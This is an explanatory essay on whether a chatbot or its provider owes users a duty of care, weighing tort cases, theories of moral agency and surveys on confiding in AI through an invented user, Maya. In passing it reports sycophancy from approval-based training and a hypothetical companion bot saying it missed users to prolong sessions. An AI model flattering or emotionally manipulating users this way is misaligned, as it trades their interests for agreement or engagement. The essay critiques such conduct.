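# Whether a conversational AI can owe its user a duty of care, and how to design for one

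## What a duty of care is, and why chatbots raise the question

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to a particular person or group. Drivers owe one to other people on the road, employers to their staff, and manufacturers to the people who use their goods. The duty exists in both ordinary morality and law, but it reaches further in morality. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators now ask whether anyone owes such a duty to the users of conversational AI programs such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which reply to typed or spoken messages in fluent language. People use these programs for routine tasks such as spreadsheets and for help with personal troubles such as divorce. A small share of users are in crisis in any given week, and some families have sued the companies after a death.

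### The duty in morals and in law

Anyone who sees a stranger about to step into a hole has a reason to shout. The stranger's parent has a stronger reason, and so does someone who promised to keep watch. Philosophers call this stronger kind of duty a special obligation. It rests on a relationship, a role, a promise or dependence, and goes beyond what everyone owes to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* lists friends, relatives, colleagues, fellow citizens and the recipients of promises as familiar examples of people to whom we owe such duties. Many of these duties are also directed, which means that we owe them to someone in particular and wrong that person if we fail. For example, a friend who forgets to collect you from hospital wrongs you, which gives you in particular a complaint against them.

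The best-known legal statement of the duty comes from Lord Atkin, a judge in the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). A woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue under. Atkin reasoned that a person must take reasonable care not to injure a "neighbour", meaning anyone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that one ought to have them in mind when acting. This closeness doesn't depend on physical distance, so a manufacturer can be a neighbour to a drinker it will never meet. On the same reasoning, a software company could be a neighbour to a user on another continent.

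Atkin also said that the legal duty is narrower than the moral one. In law, the command to love your neighbour becomes a command not to injure your neighbour, because courts cannot give a remedy for everything a moral code would condemn. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that tort law, which deals with wrongs between private persons, protects people against careless injury, including psychiatric injury, but does not in general protect their interest in getting help when they urgently need it. A passer-by who ignores a drowning stranger may behave disgracefully and still owe no damages. American law starts from a similar rule. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law quoted in CALI's *Negligence*, attaches the ordinary duty of reasonable care to conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. Much therefore depends on whether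 the company behind a chatbot is more like the passer-by, who found someone in trouble, or the ginger-beer maker, who supplied the drink.

### The four steps of a negligence claim

Negligence is the tort of careless injury, and a person who sues for it must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The Supreme Court of Canada's formulation, which the UBC Wiki reproduces, divides causation into causation in fact and causation in law. *Mustapha v Culligan* shows why the division matters.

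Mr Mustapha had drunk Culligan's bottled water for fifteen years when he saw dead flies in a bottle the company had supplied. He developed a major depressive disorder, sued, and won about 342,000 Canadian dollars at trial, but lost on appeal and again in the Supreme Court in 2008. York University's *In flies, psychological injury and remoteness of damages* (2008), a commentary openly critical of the court, explains the ruling. Culligan owed him a duty of care because makers of consumer goods owe one to consumers. It breached the standard of care, the amount of care the duty required, by letting flies into the water. He suffered real damage, and the judges treated psychological injury as no less worthy of compensation than a broken leg. Although the flies did in fact cause his illness, the court held that they did not cause it in law. The injury was too remote, because a person of "ordinary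 fortitude" would not foreseeably have fallen so ill at the sight.

The commentator's annoyance is understandable, but the rule spares people from having to plan for every hidden frailty in the strangers they deal with. The court left room for a different result when the defendant knows that the person is unusually sensitive. A water company seldom knows this about a customer, but a chatbot company may well have a record of it after a month of nightly conversations.

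The standard of care is objective, which means that a court asks what a reasonable person would have done, not how hard the defendant tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on torts gives the example of a farmer whose hayrick caught fire and burned down his neighbours' cottages. He had been warned and had done his honest best, but the court still held him liable. The claimant need only show that each step is more probable than not. She has no claim in negligence if she suffered no damage, however careless the defendant was. Morally, though, a friend who dismisses your cry for help has failed you even if you turn out to be fine.

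### Care and loyalty

A duty of care is easy to confuse with a duty of loyalty. The first requires someone to avoid causing harm through carelessness, while the second requires them not to serve rival interests, including their own, at the expense of the person they act for. The duty of loyalty distinguishes a fiduciary, someone who looks after another's interests and must put them first, as a lawyer must for a client. H2O's *Fiduciary Duties*, part of an open legal casebook, associates care with mistakes and loyalty with conflicts of interest. Courts in Delaware, where much American company law is made, scrutinize self-dealing closely but give little weight to complaints about honest mistakes.

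Lord Justice Millett, an English judge, explained in *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society* (1996), a case about a solicitor, that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" may be liable for the incompetence but has not been disloyal.

Both failures are possible with a chatbot, and they need different fixes. A company fails in care if its software misses a plain sign of distress because nobody tested it on long conversations. Suppose the company also notices that lonely users stay longer when the chatbot says it missed them, and keeps the line because longer sessions bring in money. That is a failure of loyalty, which better testing will not fix. Some proposals treat care and loyalty as a single duty. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, argue for a "duty of care" that would require companies both to take reasonable steps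 against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. The second requirement is much more demanding than the first, and a reader can accept one without the other.

### From ELIZA to the present chatbot

People began confiding in chatbots almost as soon as the first ones were built. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built a simple one called ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. Shevlin, in *All too human?*, a survey of the ethics of social chatbots, notes that many students found ELIZA easy to talk to and shared quite personal information with it. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program for months and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could continue in private. These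 are anecdotes, but Fraser and colleagues draw the same point from recent psychological research, which finds that users commonly become emotionally involved with a chatbot even though they know it is not a person.

The product has changed since ELIZA, and several of its features, including how it is trained, bear on a duty of care. A large language model, the program behind a modern chatbot, first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing. The provider, meaning the company that trains, configures or offers the chatbot, then adjusts the model using human judgments. Raters compare answers and choose the better one, some providers also collect users' thumbs up or down, and the training makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. Approval is a decent guide to whether a recipe was clear, but a poor guide to what a user needs when she wants to hear that a quarrel was entirely her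 sister's fault. The resulting tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy, or of the user's interests, is called sycophancy.

Chatbots also differ in persona. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are made for sustained social or romantic relationships. Shevlin sorts their personas into those the user designs, those the developer fixes, and the few that imitate real people. General-purpose assistants usually have a plainer manner, but they too tend to speak as "I", and Fraser and colleagues think this alone encourages users to treat them as human.

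Memory used to separate the two kinds of product more sharply than it does now. Shevlin judged ChatGPT badly suited to a lasting relationship because it could retain little of a long exchange. Providers have since added features that carry information from one chat to the next, by saving notes about the user or searching old conversations. Unlike with a human friend, whether an earlier remark affects a later answer therefore depends on design choices and the user's settings.

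Chatbots are also always available. A friend eventually gets tired and suggests sleep, but a chatbot will keep talking for as long as its user does unless someone has designed it to do otherwise.

Finally, the conversation involves a third party, the company that provides the chatbot. On the large commercial services, conversations pass through the provider's computers, where automated checks and sometimes staff can read them, and the provider can change the chatbot at any time. When Replika suspended erotic role-play in early 2023, one user whom Shevlin quotes complained that "They took away my best friend". The provider's ability to read conversations matters as much as its ability to change the chatbot, because Atkin's test depends on what one can reasonably foresee, and a company that can read a conversation can foresee more than a company that sells bottled water. But using that ability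 to protect people means looking at what they believed they were saying in private.

### How people confide in chatbots

The broadest recent figures come from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% reported at least one strong in-person friendship, so most had someone else to talk to. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup warned that its data cannot show whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots, chatbots affect their social lives, or something else explains both.

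Ease seems to be a large part of the appeal. Reuters, in *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026), reported on an Ipsos BVA poll of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. About 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with one, compared with 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists. The figures were higher for friends (68%) and parents (61%), according to the account in Insurance Journal (2026).

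*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", a broad label that includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the past six months. In May 2026, the Center surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 of these users. It found that 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, or roughly one in ten of all adult internet users. Only 31% had much trust that their conversations were private. Since 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, a duty that covered only purpose-built companions would miss most of these disclosures.

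The same activity makes up a small share of messages. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite a 2025 analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. This is compatible with the figures that count people, because someone who sends 98 messages about work and two about her marriage has confided in a chatbot, even though only 2% of her messages were personal.

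*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found four recurring reasons people turn to chatbots for support: the chatbot is always available, it allows anonymity, it does not judge, and talking to it burdens nobody. In the written answers that the Imagining the Digital Future Center published, one respondent to the American survey said, "It feels easier to ask questions without feeling judged." Huang and colleagues also found users describing dependence, unreliable mental health advice, and validation that shaded into support for delusions. People who post on Reddit about their chatbots are not representative of all users, so the study can identify motives and worries but not how common they are. In the research that Fraser and colleagues review, loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and many people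 start with practical tasks and only later come to value the company.

### The case of Maya

This report uses an invented case to test each decision. Maya is 34 and uses a general-purpose assistant for work. After a divorce, she starts talking to it every night. In week six, she mentions hopelessness. In week seven, she opens a new chat and asks a question that would seem ordinary if she had not mentioned hopelessness the week before.

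Anyone who designs that assistant, or judges it afterwards, has to decide whether the model, the company, or both owe Maya a duty of care. The obligations also depend on whether the assistant has by then become a work tool, a friend or a therapist to her. Courts and statutes already require some things of the provider. Where they set no requirement, someone has to decide how much care a reasonable provider would take with a user like her.

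The remaining questions are about design. Should the new chat have access to the week-six remark? How much candour does the assistant owe her about its own limits and her situation when the truth is unwelcome? When should it escalate, meaning take the matter beyond the chatbot to a helpline, a contact she has chosen, a human reviewer or the emergency services? The nightly habit itself may have called for some response well before week six. The provider may also owe her something if it later withdraws the model she has come to rely on. And before a real user reaches week seven, someone has to find out whether the assistant would handle it properly.

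## Deciding who owes the duty: the model, the company or both

If the assistant mishandles Maya's question in week seven, she may have a complaint against the model, the company that provides it, or both, depending on what kind of thing can owe a duty. When a bridge collapses and kills people, the survivors take their complaint to the engineers, because a bridge can't wrong anyone. A nurse who ignores a patient has personally wronged him, even if the hospital is also at fault. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could ever wrong a user in this way. Some lawyers now propose giving AI systems legal duties like a nurse's without any of a nurse's legal rights.

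### What it takes to be bound by a duty

Philosophers call a being a "moral agent" if it can have duties and can fairly be held responsible for breaking them. Dogs and toddlers act, but they are not moral agents. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma sets out the usual view, which has two requirements. A moral agent must choose its acts freely, unlike someone made helplessly angry by a drug that another person injected into him. It must also know right from wrong. That means having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", understanding basic principles such as the one against causing harm, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

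Himma and the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz both tie all this to accountability. In *Moral zombies* (2021), Véliz describes accountable beings as answerable to others for how they live. Accountability matters especially for a directed duty, because the person wronged can ask for an explanation, expect an apology and forgive, and nobody else can forgive on her behalf. A model that owed Maya care would therefore have to understand the reasons for caring, control its conduct accordingly, and answer to her when it failed.

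Current models grasp reasons well, judging by what they write. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) uses a list from earlier work of the abilities that make up understanding why something is so, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. A good chatbot can explain why a remark about hopelessness changes the meaning of a later question, and can apply the point to a new example. Users can also change a chatbot's answers by arguing with it, so Véliz's 2021 claim that an algorithm can only be programmed, not persuaded with good reasons, no longer describes how chatbots behave. But bad arguments change their answers too, and a sycophantic chatbot that tends to agree with whoever spoke last is not responding to reasons.

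Control is more doubtful. Semler requires "regulative control", meaning that the agent weighs reasons and would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. The assistant may have a little of this control, because it may well answer Maya's week-seven question differently if it can see her week-six remark. But the provider designed the memory feature that determines whether it can see the remark, writes the model's standing instructions, and can replace the model overnight. Outside influence alone can't rule out moral agency, since people are shaped by their parents and still count as moral agents. But the provider has more control over the model than parents have over an adult child, whose character they can't rewrite at will.

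Current chatbots do worst on answerability. The assistant can produce an apology on request, but it has no money to compensate Maya and may keep no record of the failure once the chat ends. It cannot promise that the next version will do better, because the provider decides that. If a directed duty requires all three abilities, the assistant does not owe Maya one. Philosophers still disagree about whether a better system could owe such a duty, and whether some duties require less than full moral agency.

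### Whether a duty requires feeling

Véliz argues that no amount of added skill would make a machine a moral agent if it cannot feel. She uses the thought experiment of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the vulnerable, but Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what hurt feels like. This doesn't require having felt every kind of pain, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But for a being that has never felt anything, "values" are only a list of weighted items. A robot may carry your shopping as a kind person would, but your aching arms only trigger its instructions and don't give it a reason to help. Himma reaches a similar conclusion from accountability, because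 praise and censure make sense only towards a being that can feel something like pride or shame.

Véliz adds that rules are only proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wants to prevent suffering might tell a system never to make people cry, and the system would then go wrong when a child needed a vaccination. The programmer can add an exception, but the system will fail again in the next unforeseen case. A rule to offer a helpline whenever a message mentions suicide would fail Maya in the same way, because her week-seven question looks ordinary. The objection applies less directly to language models, which don't work from a list of handwritten rules, but their training also relies on a proxy, the approval of the people who rate the answers.

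In the main reply, Semler distinguishes feeling pain from having information about pain available for reasoning and memory, and argues that the information is enough. A being that never felt pain could still know how pain changes what people do, that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. One of her examples is close to Maya's situation. Mel has been sad but never depressed, and a depressed person could fairly object if Mel claimed to understand depression because she had been sad. Any understanding Mel has of depression must come from another source. Similarly, people have no idea what an octopus feels, but they know that it is wrong to make one suffer.

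These examples show that a moral agent need not share the particular feeling at stake, but Mel and the octopus's defenders all feel something, so the examples leave open whether an agent could have no feelings at all. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without any experience. She therefore calls her claim partly speculative, and asks her opponents to explain what even a little feeling contributes. Véliz would point to psychopaths, who can discuss moral arguments intelligently but lack guilt and sympathy, and who on her view cannot appreciate morality. Semler answers that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, or may have wider problems with self-control.

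The disagreement affects Maya's case less than one might expect. Semler also rules out simple chatbots and cash machines as moral agents, and thinks a genuine artificial moral agent is still a long way off. Her argument removes one reason for saying that a model could never owe anyone care, but it doesn't show that any model does now.

### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define moral agency without requiring feeling, an approach they call "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent must be able to change its state in response to a stimulus, change its state without one, and change the rules by which its state changes. They then set a moral threshold on the agent's observable behaviour. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. They don't require free will, mental states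 or responsibility, so animals and organisations can also qualify as moral agents.

Whether something counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Maya sees only messages, so the assistant seems to her to adapt as it learns her habits. An engineer who sees a fixed model and a file of saved notes might say that only the file has changed. A chatbot that only replies to messages may also fail the requirement that an agent can change state without a stimulus, while one that sends unprompted check-ins is more likely to meet it.

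This approach lets us call the assistant's conduct bad, and correct or withdraw the assistant, without first settling what consciousness is. Floridi and Sanders hold an agent accountable for a harm if it is the source of that harm, but responsible only if it has the right kind of intentions. A duty in this sense is a standard that the assistant's behaviour meets or violates. If the assistant violates it, Maya has a reason to want the assistant fixed, but this kind of duty doesn't identify anyone who owes her an explanation.

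Véliz rejects even this. She says that tornadoes also operate without human help, and that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can hold it responsible. The disagreement is partly about words, since replacing "moral agent" with "source of harm" would keep most of what is useful in the proposal.

Véliz's larger, practical worry is that if people blame the software, those who designed, commissioned and audited it will escape blame, and others will build the next system more recklessly. Locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because the robot does not value its freedom. These concerns are a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but they are not evidence about what models are. A model and its maker could in principle both be at fault.

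### Why the company owes a duty in any case

Air Canada tried to shift the blame in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case in the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia. AI Standard of Care's *AI Chatbot Liability & Customer Service Standard of Care*, a page on a legal website, recounts the facts. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Ontario for his grandmother's funeral. The airline's chatbot told him he could book a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount on completed travel, and it refused him a refund.

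Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for what it told customers. The tribunal found this argument remarkable and said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It held that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The decision shows that a company gains little by blaming its chatbot when the law does not recognise the chatbot as a person, but a small-claims ruling about an air fare cannot settle what a company owes someone in Maya's position.

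Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, give a moral argument for the same conclusion. They start from the modest principle that people and companies are responsible for a harm they contribute to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. They then compare chatbots with novels and video games, because they think users often treat a chatbot as a fictional character, which moves them even though they know it isn't real.

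The comparison depends on what the maker can see and change after release. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, but he could not watch his readers or alter their copies. Game developers have more control. Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, used data on players' behaviour to detect abuse and intervene automatically. Chatbot companies can monitor individual conversations, interrupt them and update the product for as long as it runs. They can recognise and address kinds of harm even though they cannot predict each reply.

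Voinea and colleagues also hold the companies responsible for making the fiction "leaky". A novel has chapters and an end, while a chatbot appears in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers what its user told it, and may say that it missed her. If the design makes it harder for users to tell fiction from reality, the company can't dismiss the results as user error. If serious harms persist despite real efforts to prevent them, the company may have to withdraw the product.

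The fictional frame fits a companion character better than it fits Maya, who began with spreadsheets and may never have pretended anything. The argument from foresight and control doesn't depend on that frame. Voinea and colleagues argue that a company can't escape responsibility by not monitoring conversations, because it can foresee some risks from the design alone. Their argument is weaker for a model that people download and run on their own computers, because its maker can't monitor or correct it and in that respect is closer to Goethe.

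This establishes that the company owes a duty, but not that only the company does. That conclusion also requires Véliz's claim that the model cannot owe anything. Harcourt (2025), in *What should we do about chatbots*, leans toward Véliz's view when he urges users to learn to see chatbots as tools and not as new members of the human community. Calling a chatbot a tool does not free anyone from a duty. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, a proposal for fiduciary design, points out that the obligation can fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

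### Legal duties without legal personhood

An AI can have legal duties without being a moral agent, because legislators can impose duties for practical reasons. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer for someone, should refuse illegal orders. But existing law imposes duties on persons, and AI systems are not persons. O'Keefe's essay *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so. The proposed solution is a new status, "legal actor", under which the law would treat certain actions as the AI's own and impose duties on it without granting it any rights.

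Legal systems already give rights to children, people in comas and some rivers while imposing fewer duties on them than on a competent adult, or none at all. The troubling precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues raise and reject as a model. They suggest that no later examples exist because every natural being that can follow legal reasoning is human, and so has rights.

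Their best argument answers the objection that AI systems are only tools, and that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. They reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They offer some evidence that AI systems can reason about rules. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, though it recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and recall is a smaller obstacle for a system that can look the rule up. They acknowledge that a harder problem is whether training can reliably make a capable system obey the rules it understands.

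Many legal duties also depend on a state of mind, such as intent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may be largely a disposition to pursue a goal and avoid whatever would obstruct it, which a system could have without feeling anything. Negligence is an easier case, because the test is what a reasonable person would have done. A court may still ask what the defendant knew, which for Maya's assistant might mean whether the week-six remark was in the text it was processing when it answered.

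Developers and those who direct AI agents would still have to make sure that the agents follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite the principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI in place of a person. Under that principle, a company that replaced its advice line staff with a chatbot would owe callers as much care as before.

The law could achieve much of this without giving the AI any duties. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, and hold the company liable if so. O'Keefe calls this the "fictive" approach. A 2025 Rhode Island bill took this approach, making developers of certain models liable for some injuries to third parties if the model's conduct would count as negligence in an adult of sound mind.

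O'Keefe prefers actual duties, partly because AIs will become harder to compare with humans. No human adviser talks to hundreds of people at once, remembers everything or erases her own memory. O'Keefe also points to the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. A court could apply that rule to the company behind an AI only if the AI had committed a wrong, which would require the AI to have a duty of its own. This second reason matters less for chatbots, because a company can be liable for its own carelessness in building or running one, which is the basis on which Moffatt won.

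Enforcement is the main weakness of any scheme that places duties on the AI itself. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. She observes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. A duty on Maya's assistant would do little for her unless a human officeholder of this kind were answerable for it.

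### The responsibility gap

These proposals stem from a worry that harm might occur for which no one can be held to account. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes such a responsibility gap from the familiar difficulty of working out which of several careless people was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that computers invite this worry because technology complicates the traditional picture of a person whose action has clear and direct consequences. The engineers did not intend the reply that hurt Maya and could not have predicted its wording, and the model is not a moral agent, so it can seem that no one is responsible for the reply.

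But companies already answer for harms they did not foresee in detail. The ginger-beer maker in Lord Atkin's case did not know which bottle held a snail or who would drink from it. It was enough that the maker could foresee that dirty bottles would make people ill. Likewise, Voinea and colleagues say that a company cannot tell which of its users will grow attached to a chatbot, but can foresee from the design that some will. The provider could have predicted that some users in crisis would mention the crisis in one chat and ask something dangerous in another, even though it could not have predicted Maya's question.

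A few gaps remain. Voinea and colleagues accept that some harms are truly unpredictable, in which case nobody has been careless. Ordinary accidents leave people without a remedy in the same way. Rajagopalan warns of a different gap, in which an AI agent acts with no identifiable human behind it. Maya's assistant, however, comes from an identifiable company. If one company trained the model and another built the app, a court may have trouble dividing the blame, but the user can still pursue both.

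The reply raises a puzzle for Véliz and Himma. A company feels nothing either, so if a company can owe Maya care, it is not obvious why a model could not. Semler notes that many theorists count corporations as moral agents without thinking them conscious. She also gives the natural answer to the puzzle, that corporations contain conscious people. Someone at the provider can understand what happened to Maya, be ashamed of it and change the product. A model contains no such people, so it would have to be able to do these things itself.

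### Owing care and behaving as if one did

The statement "the assistant must take care with Maya" can mean that the assistant owes her care, so that she has a complaint against it if it fails. It can also mean that the assistant must behave as a careful adviser would, because the company owes her care and provides it through the assistant. Maya might not notice the difference while things go well. Designers can train and test for careful behaviour without deciding whether the model understands anything.

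Suppose, though, that the assistant treats her week-seven question as routine, and that she comes to serious harm and later recovers. If the assistant owed her care, then by apologizing it would admit that it had wronged her. Otherwise, "I'm sorry, I should have noticed" is text that the company's product generated. The words might comfort her, but they could also mislead her about who was at fault, and they would not replace an apology from someone at the company who can change the product.

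The company would pay any compensation whether the duty fell on it or on the assistant, because the assistant owns nothing. A legal duty on the assistant could still give the user's lawyers another way to claim against the company, by holding it liable for the assistant's conduct much as an employer is liable for an employee's.

The two readings differ most on blame. If only the company owes care, Maya can blame it for what its people did, such as shipping a memory feature they had never tested with a user in distress. Saying "the model made a mistake" would then explain how the harm happened but excuse nobody. If the assistant also owed her care, the company would be just as much to blame, but she could resent the assistant too, much as a patient can blame both a nurse and the hospital that failed to train the nurse.

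Who owes the duty matters even if Maya is not harmed and so has no claim in negligence. On present evidence, any moral failure towards her is the company's, so it is imprecise to say that the assistant let her down.

### If models were moral patients or moral agents

A moral patient is a being that others can owe something to. Babies and many animals are moral patients without being moral agents. Philosophers have usually assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but Semler's argument puts this in doubt. If being a moral patient requires consciousness and being a moral agent does not, a future model might owe Maya care even if nobody owed the model anything.

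A model that could suffer would be a moral patient, but it would not owe Maya anything unless it could also grasp reasons, control its conduct and answer for it. Its suffering would not cancel what the company owed her, though it could make the company's position harder. Véliz says that we need no permission to modify or end an algorithm because it does not care about its own existence. If a model did care, the company might also owe something to the model, which could limit its power to alter the model at will. That power is a large part of what makes the company responsible to Maya. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether AI systems might one day have interests that the law should protect, and they doubt that people would withhold rights indefinitely from systems that had become socially and legally important.

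If a model became a moral agent, Maya could have a complaint against the model itself. The company would still owe her care, because it chose to offer her the model and profits from the conversation. Similarly, an employer still owes its customers care when it hires a competent adult, although it may reasonably leave more to that employee's judgment.

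## Deciding what kind of relationship it is: friend, therapist, clinician or fiduciary

Suppose Maya had made her week-six remark about hopelessness to a person instead. A close friend might have come over that evening. A therapist would have asked about it carefully and kept the answer confidential, and a doctor might have reviewed her medication. Her divorce lawyer would probably have said something kind and gone back to the settlement. What each of them owes her depends on their relationship to her. The company behind her assistant also owes her care, and its designers have to decide which of these people, if any, the assistant should behave like.

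### Where special obligations come from

A promise is the least controversial source of a special obligation, because the person who made it chose to be bound. Voluntarists hold that every special obligation comes from some choice. But most of us never promised our friends anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Some voluntarists therefore say that a commitment can build up through a series of acts, none of which would be enough on its own. Somebody who answers a friend's call every night for a month has taken on a commitment, even if she never said so.

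The provider of Maya's assistant chose to sell a product that answers at any hour, and it should keep the promises in its advertisements and terms. But it can insist that it agreed only to supply software. If the assistant writes "I'm always here for you", nobody at the company decided to make that promise. Tacit consent doesn't do much to establish a wider duty either. According to the philosopher A. John Simmons, a person consents by silence only if she knows that the situation calls for consent and what would count as giving it. There was no such moment on the night Maya first typed something about her marriage.

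Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that our responsibilities come from other people's vulnerability to us, and so extend well beyond the people to whom we have made promises. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a post on an ethics blog, words this as a duty to protect other people's interests "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to our choices or dependent on them. The principle fits Maya's situation well because the company decides whether the assistant can connect her two remarks and whether it will still exist next month, and she has no say in either. Her claim also grows with her dependence, from very little in week one to a good deal by week six.

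Most philosophers who write about special obligations now deny that all such obligations reduce to one general principle. They object that we help our friends because they are our friends, and that a theory based only on vulnerability leaves this out. That is a fair complaint about Goodin's account of friends, but it has less force here because there may be no friendship. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, from the same blog, accepts that special duties need not come from a voluntary act, but adds that many involve choice and reciprocity as well as vulnerability. The company's duty to Maya looks like such a mixture, since the company chose to offer a product that people would foreseeably come to depend on.

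Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship such as friendship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of reasons to do things for the other person. Anyone with good reason to value the relationship in this way therefore has good reason to accept its obligations. The Stanford entry tests this with an imaginary reading group whose founders declare everyone on the west side of town a member. A resident might have good reason to value belonging to the group, but she seems to break no obligation by staying at home.

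By Scheffler's argument, Maya would have obligations to the assistant if she had good reason to value their nightly conversations for their own sake. Oddly, the assistant would have none to her unless it also had reason to value the relationship, which is hard to make sense of if it has no interests or experiences. The company has a reason to value Maya's business, but only as a means to revenue.

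A fourth source is invited reliance. Clare Huntington, a law professor quoted in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, says, "When you build for trust, you inherit duties of care." A hotel that puts a lifeguard's chair beside its pool has promised nothing, but parents will watch their children less closely because of it. If the chair is always empty, the hotel has wronged them. John Stuart Mill, whom the Stanford entry quotes, thought that few things hurt people more than being let down, just when they need help, by something they have long trusted. An expectation can't create a duty by itself, or the reading group could bind its neighbours by expecting them to attend. It matters that the hotel caused the expectation and gains from it. A company that gives its assistant a warm manner and a memory for personal details also causes its users' expectations and gains from them.

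Receiving a confidence may itself create a duty. The Stanford entry mentions Henry Richardson's argument that people who learn of someone's need because she waived her privacy acquire a duty to help her. How this applies is less clear when only software has processed what a user confided. The company could say that nobody there learned of the need, but it also decided that no employee would read the conversation.

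### What is left if the assistant feels nothing

The vulnerability and reliance accounts require an agent that can foresee how its choices will affect another person and can choose differently. A company can do that, so both accounts still apply even if the assistant has no inner life. The voluntary undertaking account applies only to what the company has actually undertaken. Scheffler's account fails unless the assistant has something at stake.

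*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes caring about someone, which means wanting them to do well for their own sake, from caring behaviour, which means meeting their needs for whatever reason. A nurse may grow fond of a patient, but she washes and feeds him because that is her job, and she would probably stop if the hospital stopped paying her. An assistant can provide caring behaviour, but if present systems are not sentient, as the paper assumes, it can't care about anyone.

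The loss is much greater in some roles than in others. If Maya discovered that a friend had listened to her every night only because somebody was paying him, she would conclude that he had never been her friend, but she would expect to pay a therapist. A company and its software can therefore take on duties to act in a certain way, but not duties to have a certain motive.

Earp and colleagues also call the user's relationship with a chatbot "layered", because a provider operates the chatbot. They compare this to a family hiring a nanny. Her relationship with the parents is mainly a transaction, while her relationship with the child is mainly one of care. If the parents can no longer afford her, they will try to prepare the child for her departure, and the nanny may well worry about the child too. With a commercial chatbot, the provider has no intrinsic interest in the user's attachment and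 the chatbot can't worry, so any similar protection for the user has to come from a duty.

### Comparing the four roles

People judge the same words differently depending on who says them. Earp and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss her personal life and recommends that she look elsewhere. This reply would seem like a malfunction if the chatbot were a mental health screener in a wellness app, but it might seem a sensible boundary if the chatbot were a maths tutor.

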